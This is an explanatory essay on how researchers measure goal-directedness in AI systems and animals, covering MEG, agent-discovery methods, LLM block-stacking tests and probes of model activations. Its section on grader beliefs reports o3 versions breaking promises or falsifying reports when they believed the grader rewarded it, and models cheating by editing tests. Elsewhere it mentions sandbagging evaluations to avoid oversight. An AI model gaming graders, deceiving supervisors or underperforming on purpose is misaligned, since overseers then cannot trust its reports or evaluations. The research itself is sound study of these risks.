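Any system gets a perfect score on a goal that gives 1 to whatever the system actually does and 0 to anything else. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* applies this construction to a creature that just twitches on the ground. Requiring goals to be about outcomes instead of actions doesn't remove the problem. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a reply to Rohin Shah on the LessWrong forum, gives 1 to the actual consequences of an object's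 behaviour and 0 to any others, so a dropped plate perfectly maximises the goal of having its shards land exactly where they did.

Shah used the point against a common argument about AI risk. Some theorems show that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it maximises expected utility, and people had inferred from this that advanced AI would pursue goals relentlessly. But the twitching creature also maximises expected utility, so the inference needs a further premise about what kind of utility function the AI has.

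The construction is empty because nobody can write down the function until they already know what the system does. Dennett illustrated the same problem with the lectern in the room where he was speaking. Everyone already knew it would stay put, so one could predict this correctly by making up a belief that it was at the centre of the civilised world and a desire to stay there above all else. A useful test has to restrict the candidate goals and compare the goal with some other way of predicting the behaviour. The two main formal proposals differ most in which alternative they use.

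### Comparing goals with mechanisms

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare a goal-based explanation of behaviour with a mechanical one. They describe an "agent" by a goal it acts to achieve, and a "device" by a rule that turns inputs into outputs. They then ask which description makes the observed behaviour more probable.

Their test case was a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. There are 24 combinations of these, and so 4²⁴, or about 10¹⁴, possible rulebooks. An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons and usually, but not always, picks the best move for getting there. Nobody knows in advance which rulebook, balloon or error rate applies, so the researchers averaged over the possibilities on each side. If they start from even odds,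 Bayes' rule gives

*P*(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *B*)

where *A* is the average probability of the path for an agent and *B* is the average for a device. The table converts some of their results into odds.

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
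| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The wasteful trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a rulebook that covers only the next cell predicts a long trip badly. In another run, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn" predicted its path far better than the goal of avoiding walls did.

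This method deals with the made-up utility function by penalizing length. In its general form, each extra bit needed to write down a goal halves the goal's starting probability. A function that lists everything the system did is about as long as the list, so the penalty cancels the benefit of its perfect predictions. By contrast, the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo has a short goal description, "it wants to win at Go", even though it only reacts to the board. A mechanical description would have to list a huge number of seemingly arbitrary values.

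But length depends on the language of the description. A rich enough language for devices includes programs that plan towards goals, so any agent also has a device description that is only slightly longer. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time. Almost anything might then look like an agent, because the time agents spend planning isn't penalised, so they would add a penalty on the agent side. They give an example of such a penalty but don't argue that it is the right size.

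The result also depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. When the researchers assumed that agents never change goals, the device explanation won easily. Once they allowed occasional changes, the agent explanation won by an even wider margin for the same path.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

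In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) compare a goal's predictions of a system's choices with random guessing instead of with a mechanism's predictions. The more the goal improves on guessing, the higher the score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

The calculation starts from a causal model, which is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects and probabilities attached. In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. *S* is the side the cheese is on, *D* is the direction the mouse takes, and *T* is whether it gets the cheese. Arrows run from *S* to *D*, because the mouse can see the cheese, and from both *S* and *D* to *T*. To test for a goal, the researchers label *D* as a decision, which is a hypothesis about the mouse, and add a utility that depends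 on *T*, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

They then need to know how a mouse with that goal would behave. If they assumed a perfect mouse, a single mistake would refute the hypothesis, so they allow for every level of success. For each level, they find the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. (A policy gives the probability of each choice in each situation, and entropy is the measure of randomness.) This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it does. For a single decision, these maximum entropy policies have the form

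*m*(*d* | *s*) = exp(β*u*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ exp(β*u*(*d*′, *s*))

where *u*(*d*, *s*) is the expected utility of choice *d* in situation *s*, and the sum runs over all the available choices *d*′. The number β says how strongly utility guides the choice. At 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes certain. A negative β describes a mouse that steers away from utility.

The score of a system with policy π for the utility function *U* is

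MEG(π, *U*) = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( ln *m*(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*k*) ) ]

Here *k* is the number of options at a decision, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts each choice, and the second measures how well a random guess predicts it. Taking the maximum selects the β that predicts best.

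Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction puts 80 per cent on the cheese, which corresponds to β = ln 2. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gets ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A model that put 90 per cent on the cheese would have a lower average log probability, −0.54. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction is certain, so its log probability is 0 and the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. If the mouse moves at random, the score is −0.69 − (−0.69) = 0.

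MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. A score of 0.69, or ln 2, means that each run of the perfect mouse doubles the odds in favour of the goal, so ten runs multiply the odds by 1,024.

They prove three properties of the score:

- **Scale does not matter.** Replacing *U* with *aU* + *b*, for any *a* other than 0, leaves the score unchanged. Utilities have no natural unit, so a mouse should not seem keener because an experimenter awards 2 points for cheese instead of 1. With β fixed at 1 it would, since the average logarithm for the perfect mouse would rise from −0.13 to −0.018. MEG avoids this because doubling the utility just halves the best β.
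- **The score has limits.** It is never below 0, which is what a random policy gets, and never above the sum of ln *k* over all decisions. A policy reaches the upper limit if it is the only best policy for the goal, or the only worst one.
- **There is no score without influence.** If nothing the system does can affect the utility, the score is 0. Every policy then earns the same, so the most random one is the only maximum entropy policy, and it predicts no better than chance.

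The first two properties imply that a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give a negative sign to the score of any policy that does worse than random. They left the sign out for simplicity, so a high score shows that the cheese influences the mouse's movements, but not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

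Comparing behaviour with chance also gives some simple mechanisms high scores. A thermostat that always turns the heating on in a cold room and off in a warm one gets the maximum score for that decision, although a one-line rule predicts its behaviour equally well. The formula omits Dennett's comparison with mechanical explanations, which Orseau and colleagues kept.

### Goals that nobody tested

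MacDermott and colleagues' formula also covers a variation they don't discuss. Suppose the grid also has a patch of shade on one side, chosen by a second coin toss. The mouse always walks to the shade and ignores the cheese. The shade is on the cheese's side half the time, so no prediction based on cheese beats a random guess, and the score for cheese is −0.69 − (−0.69) = 0. A prediction based on shade is always right, so the score for shade is 0.69.

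| Mouse | Score for cheese | Score for shade |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes to the shade | 0 | 0.69 |

The score misses any goal that nobody thought to test. A researcher who tested only for cheese-seeking could not tell the shade-seeking mouse from the one that moves at random. MacDermott and colleagues concede that a "lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness".

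The same mouse can also produce a false positive. If the shade falls on the cheese's side 80 per cent of the time, a mouse that cares only about shade will reach the cheese in 80 per cent of runs and score 0.19 for the goal of reaching it.

The researchers can widen the search by having a program find the utility function that best predicts the agent's behaviour. They tried this in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach the far corner while wind pushes it towards a cliff. When the goal was a single square, the best possible policy scored 37.8 for the true goal. When they enlarged the goal to two, three or four squares, that score fell to between 16.8 and 21.4, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the success was deliberate. But the utility functions the program found still scored between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares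 and a narrower goal than the real one predicted its behaviour better.

The search can miss the highest-scoring goal. For the single square, it found a candidate that scored 34.3, while the true goal scored 37.8, and MacDermott and colleagues say that it guarantees only a lower bound. It also considers only the variables it is given, so it would find the shade only if shade were among them. Adding every possible variable would not solve this, because if the variables include the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. This is the same problem as with the made-up utility function, and it is why MacDermott and colleagues think it would not be very insightful to score a language model against the text it writes.

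One theorem makes the search for goals easier. If a system's decisions can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one. An agent with plans for next week must therefore also show signs of directing its behaviour at tomorrow's state of the world. This helps with safety because testers can find evidence of a goal without waiting a week, though they may not be able to tell whether the agent wants tomorrow's state for itself or only as a step towards something later.

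### Willingness and ability in language models

MEG doesn't separate effort from skill. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might want the cheese badly and still score close to 0. Tom Everitt, who also worked on MEG, and another group of researchers tried to separate the two in language models. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

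GD = (actual − random) / (able − random)

where "actual" is the model's average result, "random" is the result of acting at random, and "able" is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A model can score 1 on a task that it does badly, provided it does as well as it can.

The tasks involve blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, which the model handles by writing commands. In the first task, it has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings vary with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. To test how well a model measures, the researchers gave it a separate task in which it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 towers by adding errors similar in size to the model's errors on that task to the true heights, and choosing the two blocks that looked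 tallest.

Suppose random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 16.8 cm, and the model's real towers average 15.9 cm. The score is 0.9/1.8 = 0.5, so the model achieved half of the gain over random pairs that its measuring ability allowed.

In the second task, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In the third, it also has to build the towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and one status message in five contains an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The fourth combines everything, so the model must measure, plan and build. The team ran eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI 30 times per task, with three, four and five blocks.

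Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short when they had to measure. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got three readings above 10 cm, the maximum block height. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but did not, and built a worse pair of towers than it could have. In a run of the first task, the same model measured the two most likely blocks four times each and built the best tower.

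The score differs from plain performance. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a tower that someone else had specified, but no better than the other models when it also had to plan the towers, so its score for that task was lower. Models that scored well on one task also tended to score well on the others. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model.

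The difficulty of long conversations doesn't fully explain the shortfall. The Gemini models generally did better when led through the same steps one at a time within a single conversation than when they had to organise the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below its capability.

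These results are from March and April 2025, so the ranking is little evidence of how current models compare. The method's more lasting weakness is that it assumes a model tries its hardest on the small tasks. If the model holds back on those too, "able" comes out too low and the score too high. Arghal and colleagues cite work on models that underperform in evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight, though they call the evidence for deliberate scheming limited and often anecdotal.

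A low score is also ambiguous. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. Everitt and colleagues compare this to animals that weigh a goal against saving energy. A model that measures each block once could be indifferent to the towers, or it could be strongly directed at brevity, a goal the test did not score.

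### Which objections the formal results answer

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise several objections to scores of this kind, most of them against MEG. They first consider a grid with no cheese, where every route is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as any cheese-seeker could. They conclude that the definition counts any agent as directed at anything it cannot influence.

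If the objection is that the measure gives false alarms, the property about influence resolves it, because every mouse in a grid without cheese scores 0 for cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. They are right, but this isn't a defect in a measure of evidence, because watching a mouse in a grid without cheese tells us nothing about whether it likes cheese.

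Next they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the formal result may not apply here, depending on whether the mouse counts as affecting the outcome. But the proof covers this case, because it requires only that every policy earn the same utility. This is true even if the mouse's choice changes its route into the black hole, so the score is again 0. An observer could get a positive score by giving the two routes different utilities, but that would test for a different goal.

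Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the method of Everitt and colleagues could in theory deal with such cases too. But if full effort achieves no more than random behaviour, the formula for GD divides 0 by 0 and gives no score. That may be the less misleading result, since it cannot be mistaken for a finding that the mouse has no goal.

The objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later. If the best move is the same for two of these goals in every test, they get the same score. Researchers can distinguish any two of these goals with a new test, such as offering cream cheese, but someone can always add another condition to the goal, and no theorem about MEG sets a limit on how many conditions to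 include.

Dennett's partial answer is that fewer interpretations fit a system as it becomes more complex. The state inside a simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that it is about heat. Fewer of these alternatives would fit if engineers gave the thermostat eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel. Dennett thinks rival interpretations are a negligible problem in practice for humans, the most complex such systems we know. But this reassurance relies on the human case, and a language model's behaviour in a narrow test provides far less evidence about which of two similar goals it has.

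The last example has two mice, each of which can see what the other decides. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each decision now depends on the other, so the causal arrows form a loop, which the causal models behind MEG do not allow. Methods from game theory can handle some of these cases, but the calculations grow exponentially, and the researcher has to assume in advance whether the mice are cooperating or competing.

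Part of this difficulty comes from how the diagram treats time. If each mouse can respond only to the other's earlier moves, a diagram with separate variables for each moment has no loop. One could then treat the second mouse as part of the first one's surroundings and score the first alone. But that score would hold only for that pairing, since a mouse that bluffs against a clever rival might behave differently with a slow one. The objection therefore still applies to AI agents that work with people and with one another. The amount of computation needed also remains a problem, which MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge even for single agents.

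Partly because of these problems, Rajcic and Søgaard deny that goal-directedness is objectively measurable. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system it describes. They also tried and failed to read goals from the weights of small neural networks.

Dennett had already answered a version of this charge. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked him to imagine Martians who could use physics to predict us particle by particle, without mentioning beliefs or desires, and asked whether our beliefs would then exist only from the viewpoint of less clever observers. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. A stockbroker can order the same shares by countless different movements of finger and voice, all with the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

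The two views conflict less than they seem to. Like the train passenger's speed, the mouse's score of 0.19 is exact once a researcher has specified the goal (cheese), the alternative (chance) and the environment (a grid with one piece of cheese). Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the number describes a fit, but that doesn't make it a matter of opinion.

MEG is calculated only from behaviour, so a model that behaves well just because doing so serves a harmful goal will score the same as a harmless model until a test gives it a reason to act differently.

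## Testing by intervention and by reading internal states

Experimenters can give a system a reason to act differently instead of waiting for one to arise. Psychologists have long done this with animals by spoiling a reward and watching whether the animal keeps working for it. AI researchers now run tests with a similar logic. They can also look inside a model for signs of a goal, although the information they find there may not affect what the model does.

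### Spoiling a rat's food

A rat that presses a lever for food may be pursuing a goal. After enough practice, it may instead be following a habit, in which the sight of the lever triggers a press whether or not the rat wants food. Nobody can tell which just by watching the rat press the lever.

In *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), Ray Dolan and Peter Dayan give two criteria for goal-directed action. The animal must know how the action relates to its consequences, and it must want the outcome when it chooses. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), Heyes and Dickinson defend a similar standard they had proposed in 1990. They would explain an animal's action by its mental states only if experiments show that a desire for a result and a belief that the action achieves it combine rationally to produce the action.

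The standard experiment is outcome devaluation, which changes the desire without changing the belief. *Investigating habits* describes an early version by the psychologist Adams. Rats learned to press a lever for food. Adams then made them dislike the food by pairing it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The rats then went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything. A rat that had pressed to get the food should now press less, while a rat that had pressed out of habit should keep pressing.

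In 1982 Adams trained rats to press a lever for food and then made the food unappealing. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses now pressed less, but rats that had made 500 pressed as much as rats whose food was still good, so the extra practice had apparently turned the action into a habit. Tricomi and colleagues later found a similar effect of long practice in human adults, though not every experiment with rats has found it.

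The lever must deliver no food during the test, because receiving the spoiled food would punish pressing and weaken even a habit. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports that rats given amphetamine before training kept pressing in the unrewarded test as if the food were still good. When the lever began to deliver food again, those that had received no further drug pressed less.

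During the unrewarded test, the same rats visited the food tray less often than rats whose food was still good. They had therefore learned to dislike the food, so a failed devaluation cannot explain why they kept pressing. The same animals passed the test in their tray visits and failed it in their pressing. A result from outcome devaluation applies to a particular action after a particular amount of training, not to the whole rat.

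Experimenters still use the test, sometimes in gentler forms. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice drank their fill of a flavoured liquid for 45 minutes before the test. The liquid was the flavour they had earned by pressing on one day, and a different flavour on another. After limited training, they pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned. They drank similar amounts on both days, so general fullness doesn't explain the difference.

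Failing the test doesn't prove that an animal has no goal. Heyes and Dickinson warn that the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. When rats are switched from hunger to thirst, they adjust how hard they work for sugar water only if they have already had both the sugar water and the food pellets while thirsty. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* explains that rats have to learn through direct experience that sugar water is especially satisfying when they are thirsty. An experimenter who tested rats without that experience might see no change in how hard they work and wrongly conclude that no desire was involved.

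Heyes and Dickinson also describe a pigeon whose behaviour looked purposeful until an experimenter changed the rules. The pigeon pecked at a small light that had always signalled food. The experimenter then made any peck cancel the food. The pigeon kept pecking, got nothing, and gradually stopped. Food then followed the light again, which restarted the pecking. The pigeon went through two full cycles in 40 trials. If it had wanted food and understood what pecking did, it would have learned from its success to keep holding back.

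Evolution fits animals to their usual surroundings, so even an unthinking reaction tends to look sensible there. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that experimenters can distinguish such reactions from goal-directed actions only where actions no longer have their usual consequences. Training fits AI systems to their training tasks in much the same way, so doing well on those tasks doesn't show whether a model is goal-directed.

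### Changing what an action leads to

The experimenter changed what the pigeon's pecking led to and left its appetite alone. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agency on this kind of change. The definition matches the functional test, which counts a system as an agent if it would choose differently on learning that its actions had different effects. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as any plug, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

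Their main example is another mouse looking for cheese. It starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The experimenter can move the cheese or alter the ice, and give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change.

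| What the experimenter sets up | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance after choosing left | What an agent that wants cheese does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually on the right, ordinary ice | 70% | 30% | Goes right |
| Cheese usually on the left, ordinary ice | 30% | 70% | Goes left |
| Cheese usually on the right, ice that sends the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time | 30% | 70% | Goes left |

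In the first row, a mouse that has only learned to run right can't be told apart from one that wants the cheese, but it will fail in the last two rows.

A mouse that passes responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it may care about either the cheese or where it stands. To find out which, the experimenter stops the cheese from depending on the mouse's position, for instance by handing out cheese at random wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a full set of such experiments correctly identifies every decision and goal, provided that agents learn of each change, always respond in the best way and meet a few further conditions.

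The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model left out the cheese, the same procedure would identify the mouse's position as its goal. If it included hunger, cheese might turn out to be a means as well. The method therefore only partly solves the problem of how finely to specify a goal. It can separate means from ends among the included variables, but it can't show that no relevant variable is missing. It also gives wrong results when its conditions aren't met. For example, it identifies a person and a robot assistant who share exactly the same goal as a single agent.

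Some of the results are surprising. If an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat won't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most reinforcement learners the same way. A trained system's policy would change only if someone retrained it, so the training process counts as an agent, but the trained system generally does not.

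Language models fit neither description neatly. Their adjustable values also stay fixed after training, but a model can read in its prompt that "left" now means right and act accordingly. The same model might not notice the change if nobody told it and its moves began to go wrong. An experimenter who applies this definition to a language model has to specify how the model will learn of the change, since that may affect whether it counts as goal-directed.

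A change in behaviour is not enough to show goal-directedness. The pigeon's pecking changed when pecking began to cancel the food, but never in a way that kept the food coming. Kenton and colleagues deal with this by measuring behaviour after learning has settled and assuming that it is then the best response to the new situation. Heyes and Dickinson note that the pigeon's cycle can often go on indefinitely, so there may be no settled behaviour to measure.

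### Changing what a model believes about its grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a language model's outputs. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two cases by changing what models believed about the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

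The simplest way to change the belief would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models may recognise this as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with users and wrote that graders would reward it for doing so. The researchers therefore instilled the belief by fine-tuning models on thousands of invented documents, including memos, news articles and style guides, that described the grader's preferences as established fact. The documents never showed a model acting on those preferences, because the fine-tuned models might have copied the example.

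An early version of the experiment failed. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code. It concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. To prevent such inferences, the researchers wrote documents in which the grader and another party wanted opposite things. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. For a behaviour *f*, such as writing code with double quotation marks, the measure is

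gap = *R*(grader wants *f*, other party doesn't) − *R*(other party wants *f*, grader doesn't)

where *R* is the share of runs in which the model does *f*. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap pointed to the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it was correct for the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership, but for the version trained to please users it pointed slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to incomplete training, because the original model already leaned towards the grader. This is plausible, but it means that they defend the method partly by doubting that the model had the goal they trained it to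 have.

They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 kinds of coding task, the later versions sided more with the grader on questions of style. Their preferences between users, the leadership and European law changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others, including realistic programming exercises.

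The most striking results came from a task that tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish the job only by breaking that promise. One copy of the model received documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, while the other received documents with these two preferences swapped.

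| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under one belief as under the other for the early version, and about 68 times as high for the late version. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern. A tester who saw only the 9 per cent figure would have thought the late version fairly honest.

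Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two other models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. On short tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the cheating version, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already noticed that the Kimi model seemed to have become less reward-seeking than the other, which is mild independent support for the measure.

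These numbers come from unfinished versions of o3 from a single training run, not the model that OpenAI released. A gap of zero would also be hard to interpret. The researchers had to revise their recipe and documents many times before they got reliable results, so if a new model showed no gap, they could not tell whether it ignored the grader or had not absorbed the documents. Heyes and Dickinson had the same difficulty with thirsty rats. A large gap does not show why a model seeks the grader's approval. It might want approval for its own sake, or it might seek it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining.

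### What these tests take over from the rat

Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Højmark and colleagues present their work as a form of outcome devaluation, and the comparison has limits. Outcome devaluation changes what an animal wants, while the AI tests change what actions lead to, or what the system believes will earn approval, and assume its goals stay the same. Nobody has a treatment for language models that, like lithium chloride in animals, reliably spoils one outcome and leaves everything else intact.

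Assuming stable wants is fairly safe for a rat over a few days, because hunger and thirst follow known rules. The effects of fine-tuning are less well understood. In the honesty experiment, both sets of documents made the early version of o3 break its promise less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. If so, the documents changed more than the belief they targeted. Comparing the two copies removes any side effect they share, but not one that affects only one copy.

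Devaluation also depends on following one learner throughout, so the same rat learns to press, feels sick and takes the test. In the AI experiment, two copies of a model are trained on different sets of documents and tested, but the conclusion is about the original, which was trained on neither set. The copies start out identical, an advantage no animal experiment can match because any two rats differ. However, researchers must then show that the copies still resemble the original, and Højmark and colleagues did not compare them broadly on unrelated tasks.

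Researchers who study rats also know from the start that food is worth testing. Researchers who study a language model have to guess which parties or outcomes might matter to it. A model that follows the grader over its users might follow something else over the grader, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, and this experiment would not reveal that.

### Reading a map from a model's activations

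Arghal and colleagues studied both the behaviour and the internal states of GPT-OSS-20B, the model they had placed in a grid. They first compared its moves with the best possible ones on 300 grids. About 97 per cent of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. It made no mistakes on grids without walls, but a third of its moves in full mazes were wrong. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just relying on a habit such as heading for one corner.

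The researchers also tested the agent in grids with a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the agent no longer needed the key but still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Non-optimal moves were rare in these grids, and some would have led towards the key by chance, so the 75 per cent figure is weaker evidence of attraction to the key than it looks.

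In another grid, the agent had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it. It picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71 against 76 per cent). Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. It may have a leftover goal of collecting keys or may drift towards them out of habit, and we can't tell which from the number of pickups. An experimenter could adapt the rat studies by telling the agent that touching a key now loses the game, then checking whether it still heads for one.

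The researchers used probes to look inside the model. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal states. Here the states were activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular input. The network's weights, or adjustable values, stay the same from one input to the next.

The researchers gave a probe some of the model's activations and the coordinates of one cell, and trained it to classify the cell as agent, goal, wall or empty. They repeated this for every cell to draw the grid as the model seemed to represent it. The probe classified about 70 per cent of cells correctly using activations from just before the model began to reason. A simpler linear probe did much worse, so the model does not store the map in a form that is easy to read. The first probe found most goal cells but also labelled neighbouring cells as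 the goal. Its best single guess at the goal's location was on average less than two steps off.

After the model had reasoned, the map was harder to recover, with accuracy falling from 75 to 60 per cent, but the model's next move was easier to predict. A probe that predicted the next ten moves got the first one right 41.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before reasoning gave better predictions, but even those predictions were right for only 7.3 per cent of five-move sequences.

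Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the model's focus from its surroundings to its next action. But they read activations at only a few points in the text, and the model can attend to the grid at any time. A map that has become weaker at those points may still be available elsewhere.

An agent that is mistaken about where the goal is may head purposefully for the wrong square, and the decoded maps suggest that this explains some of the wrong moves. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe recovered. Many of the agent's failures may therefore have come from mistaken beliefs about the grid rather than indifference to the goal.

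A weakness of this evidence is that, overall, the agent's moves fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded map, which is odd if the map was guiding them. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to using only the single most likely position for the agent and for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But each extra candidate also makes it more likely that a move will fit the map by chance.

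A more direct test is to alter the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. The researchers took activations from a grid with the goal or the agent in a different place and inserted them while the model worked on the original grid. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the model's answer. Replacing activations in a single layer at the points where the probes had decoded the map had no effect.

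Heyes and Dickinson raised a similar doubt about animals. They asked how anyone could know that a bee's "cognitive map" is a map for the bee, and not just for the scientist studying it, unless the bee acts sensibly given what the map contains. The probes show that GPT-OSS-20B's activations contain a rough map that a scientist can use, but the evidence that the model uses the same map is weaker.

### A thousand small networks

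Rajcic and Søgaard, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more sceptical about reading goals from a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks to sort data points, each on one of two tasks, then tested whether a probe could identify each network's task from its weights. The probe did no better than chance, and a more flexible one also failed. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network.

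The experiment shares little with the work on GPT-OSS-20B beyond the word "probe":

| | Rajcic and Søgaard | Arghal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe reads | Weights | Activations |
| Whose states it compares | Up to 1,000 separate networks | One network on many grids |
| What the networks do | Sort points into two groups | Choose moves towards a goal square |
| What the probe looks for | Which task the network learned | Positions and upcoming moves |

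Reading weights across separate networks is harder than reading representations within one, because two networks can do the same thing with quite different weights, while a single network tends to represent things in one consistent way. The probe's failure also doesn't show that the information was missing. A network's weights determine everything it does, so if two networks sort points differently, their weights must differ too. Either some networks could have solved both tasks, or the probe missed a real difference. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the type of probe may have caused the failure. It is also doubtful that a network that sorts points has a goal at all.

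Their two general arguments are stronger than the experiment. One is that different systems can implement the same goal in very different ways, and a single system may contain several mechanisms for pursuing it. A probe that has learned to recognise cheese-seeking in one mouse may therefore miss it in another. The single-sample problem makes this worse, because researchers have to train a probe on examples they already regard as goal-directed. If all the examples come from similar systems, the probe may learn to recognise that kind of system instead of goals in general.

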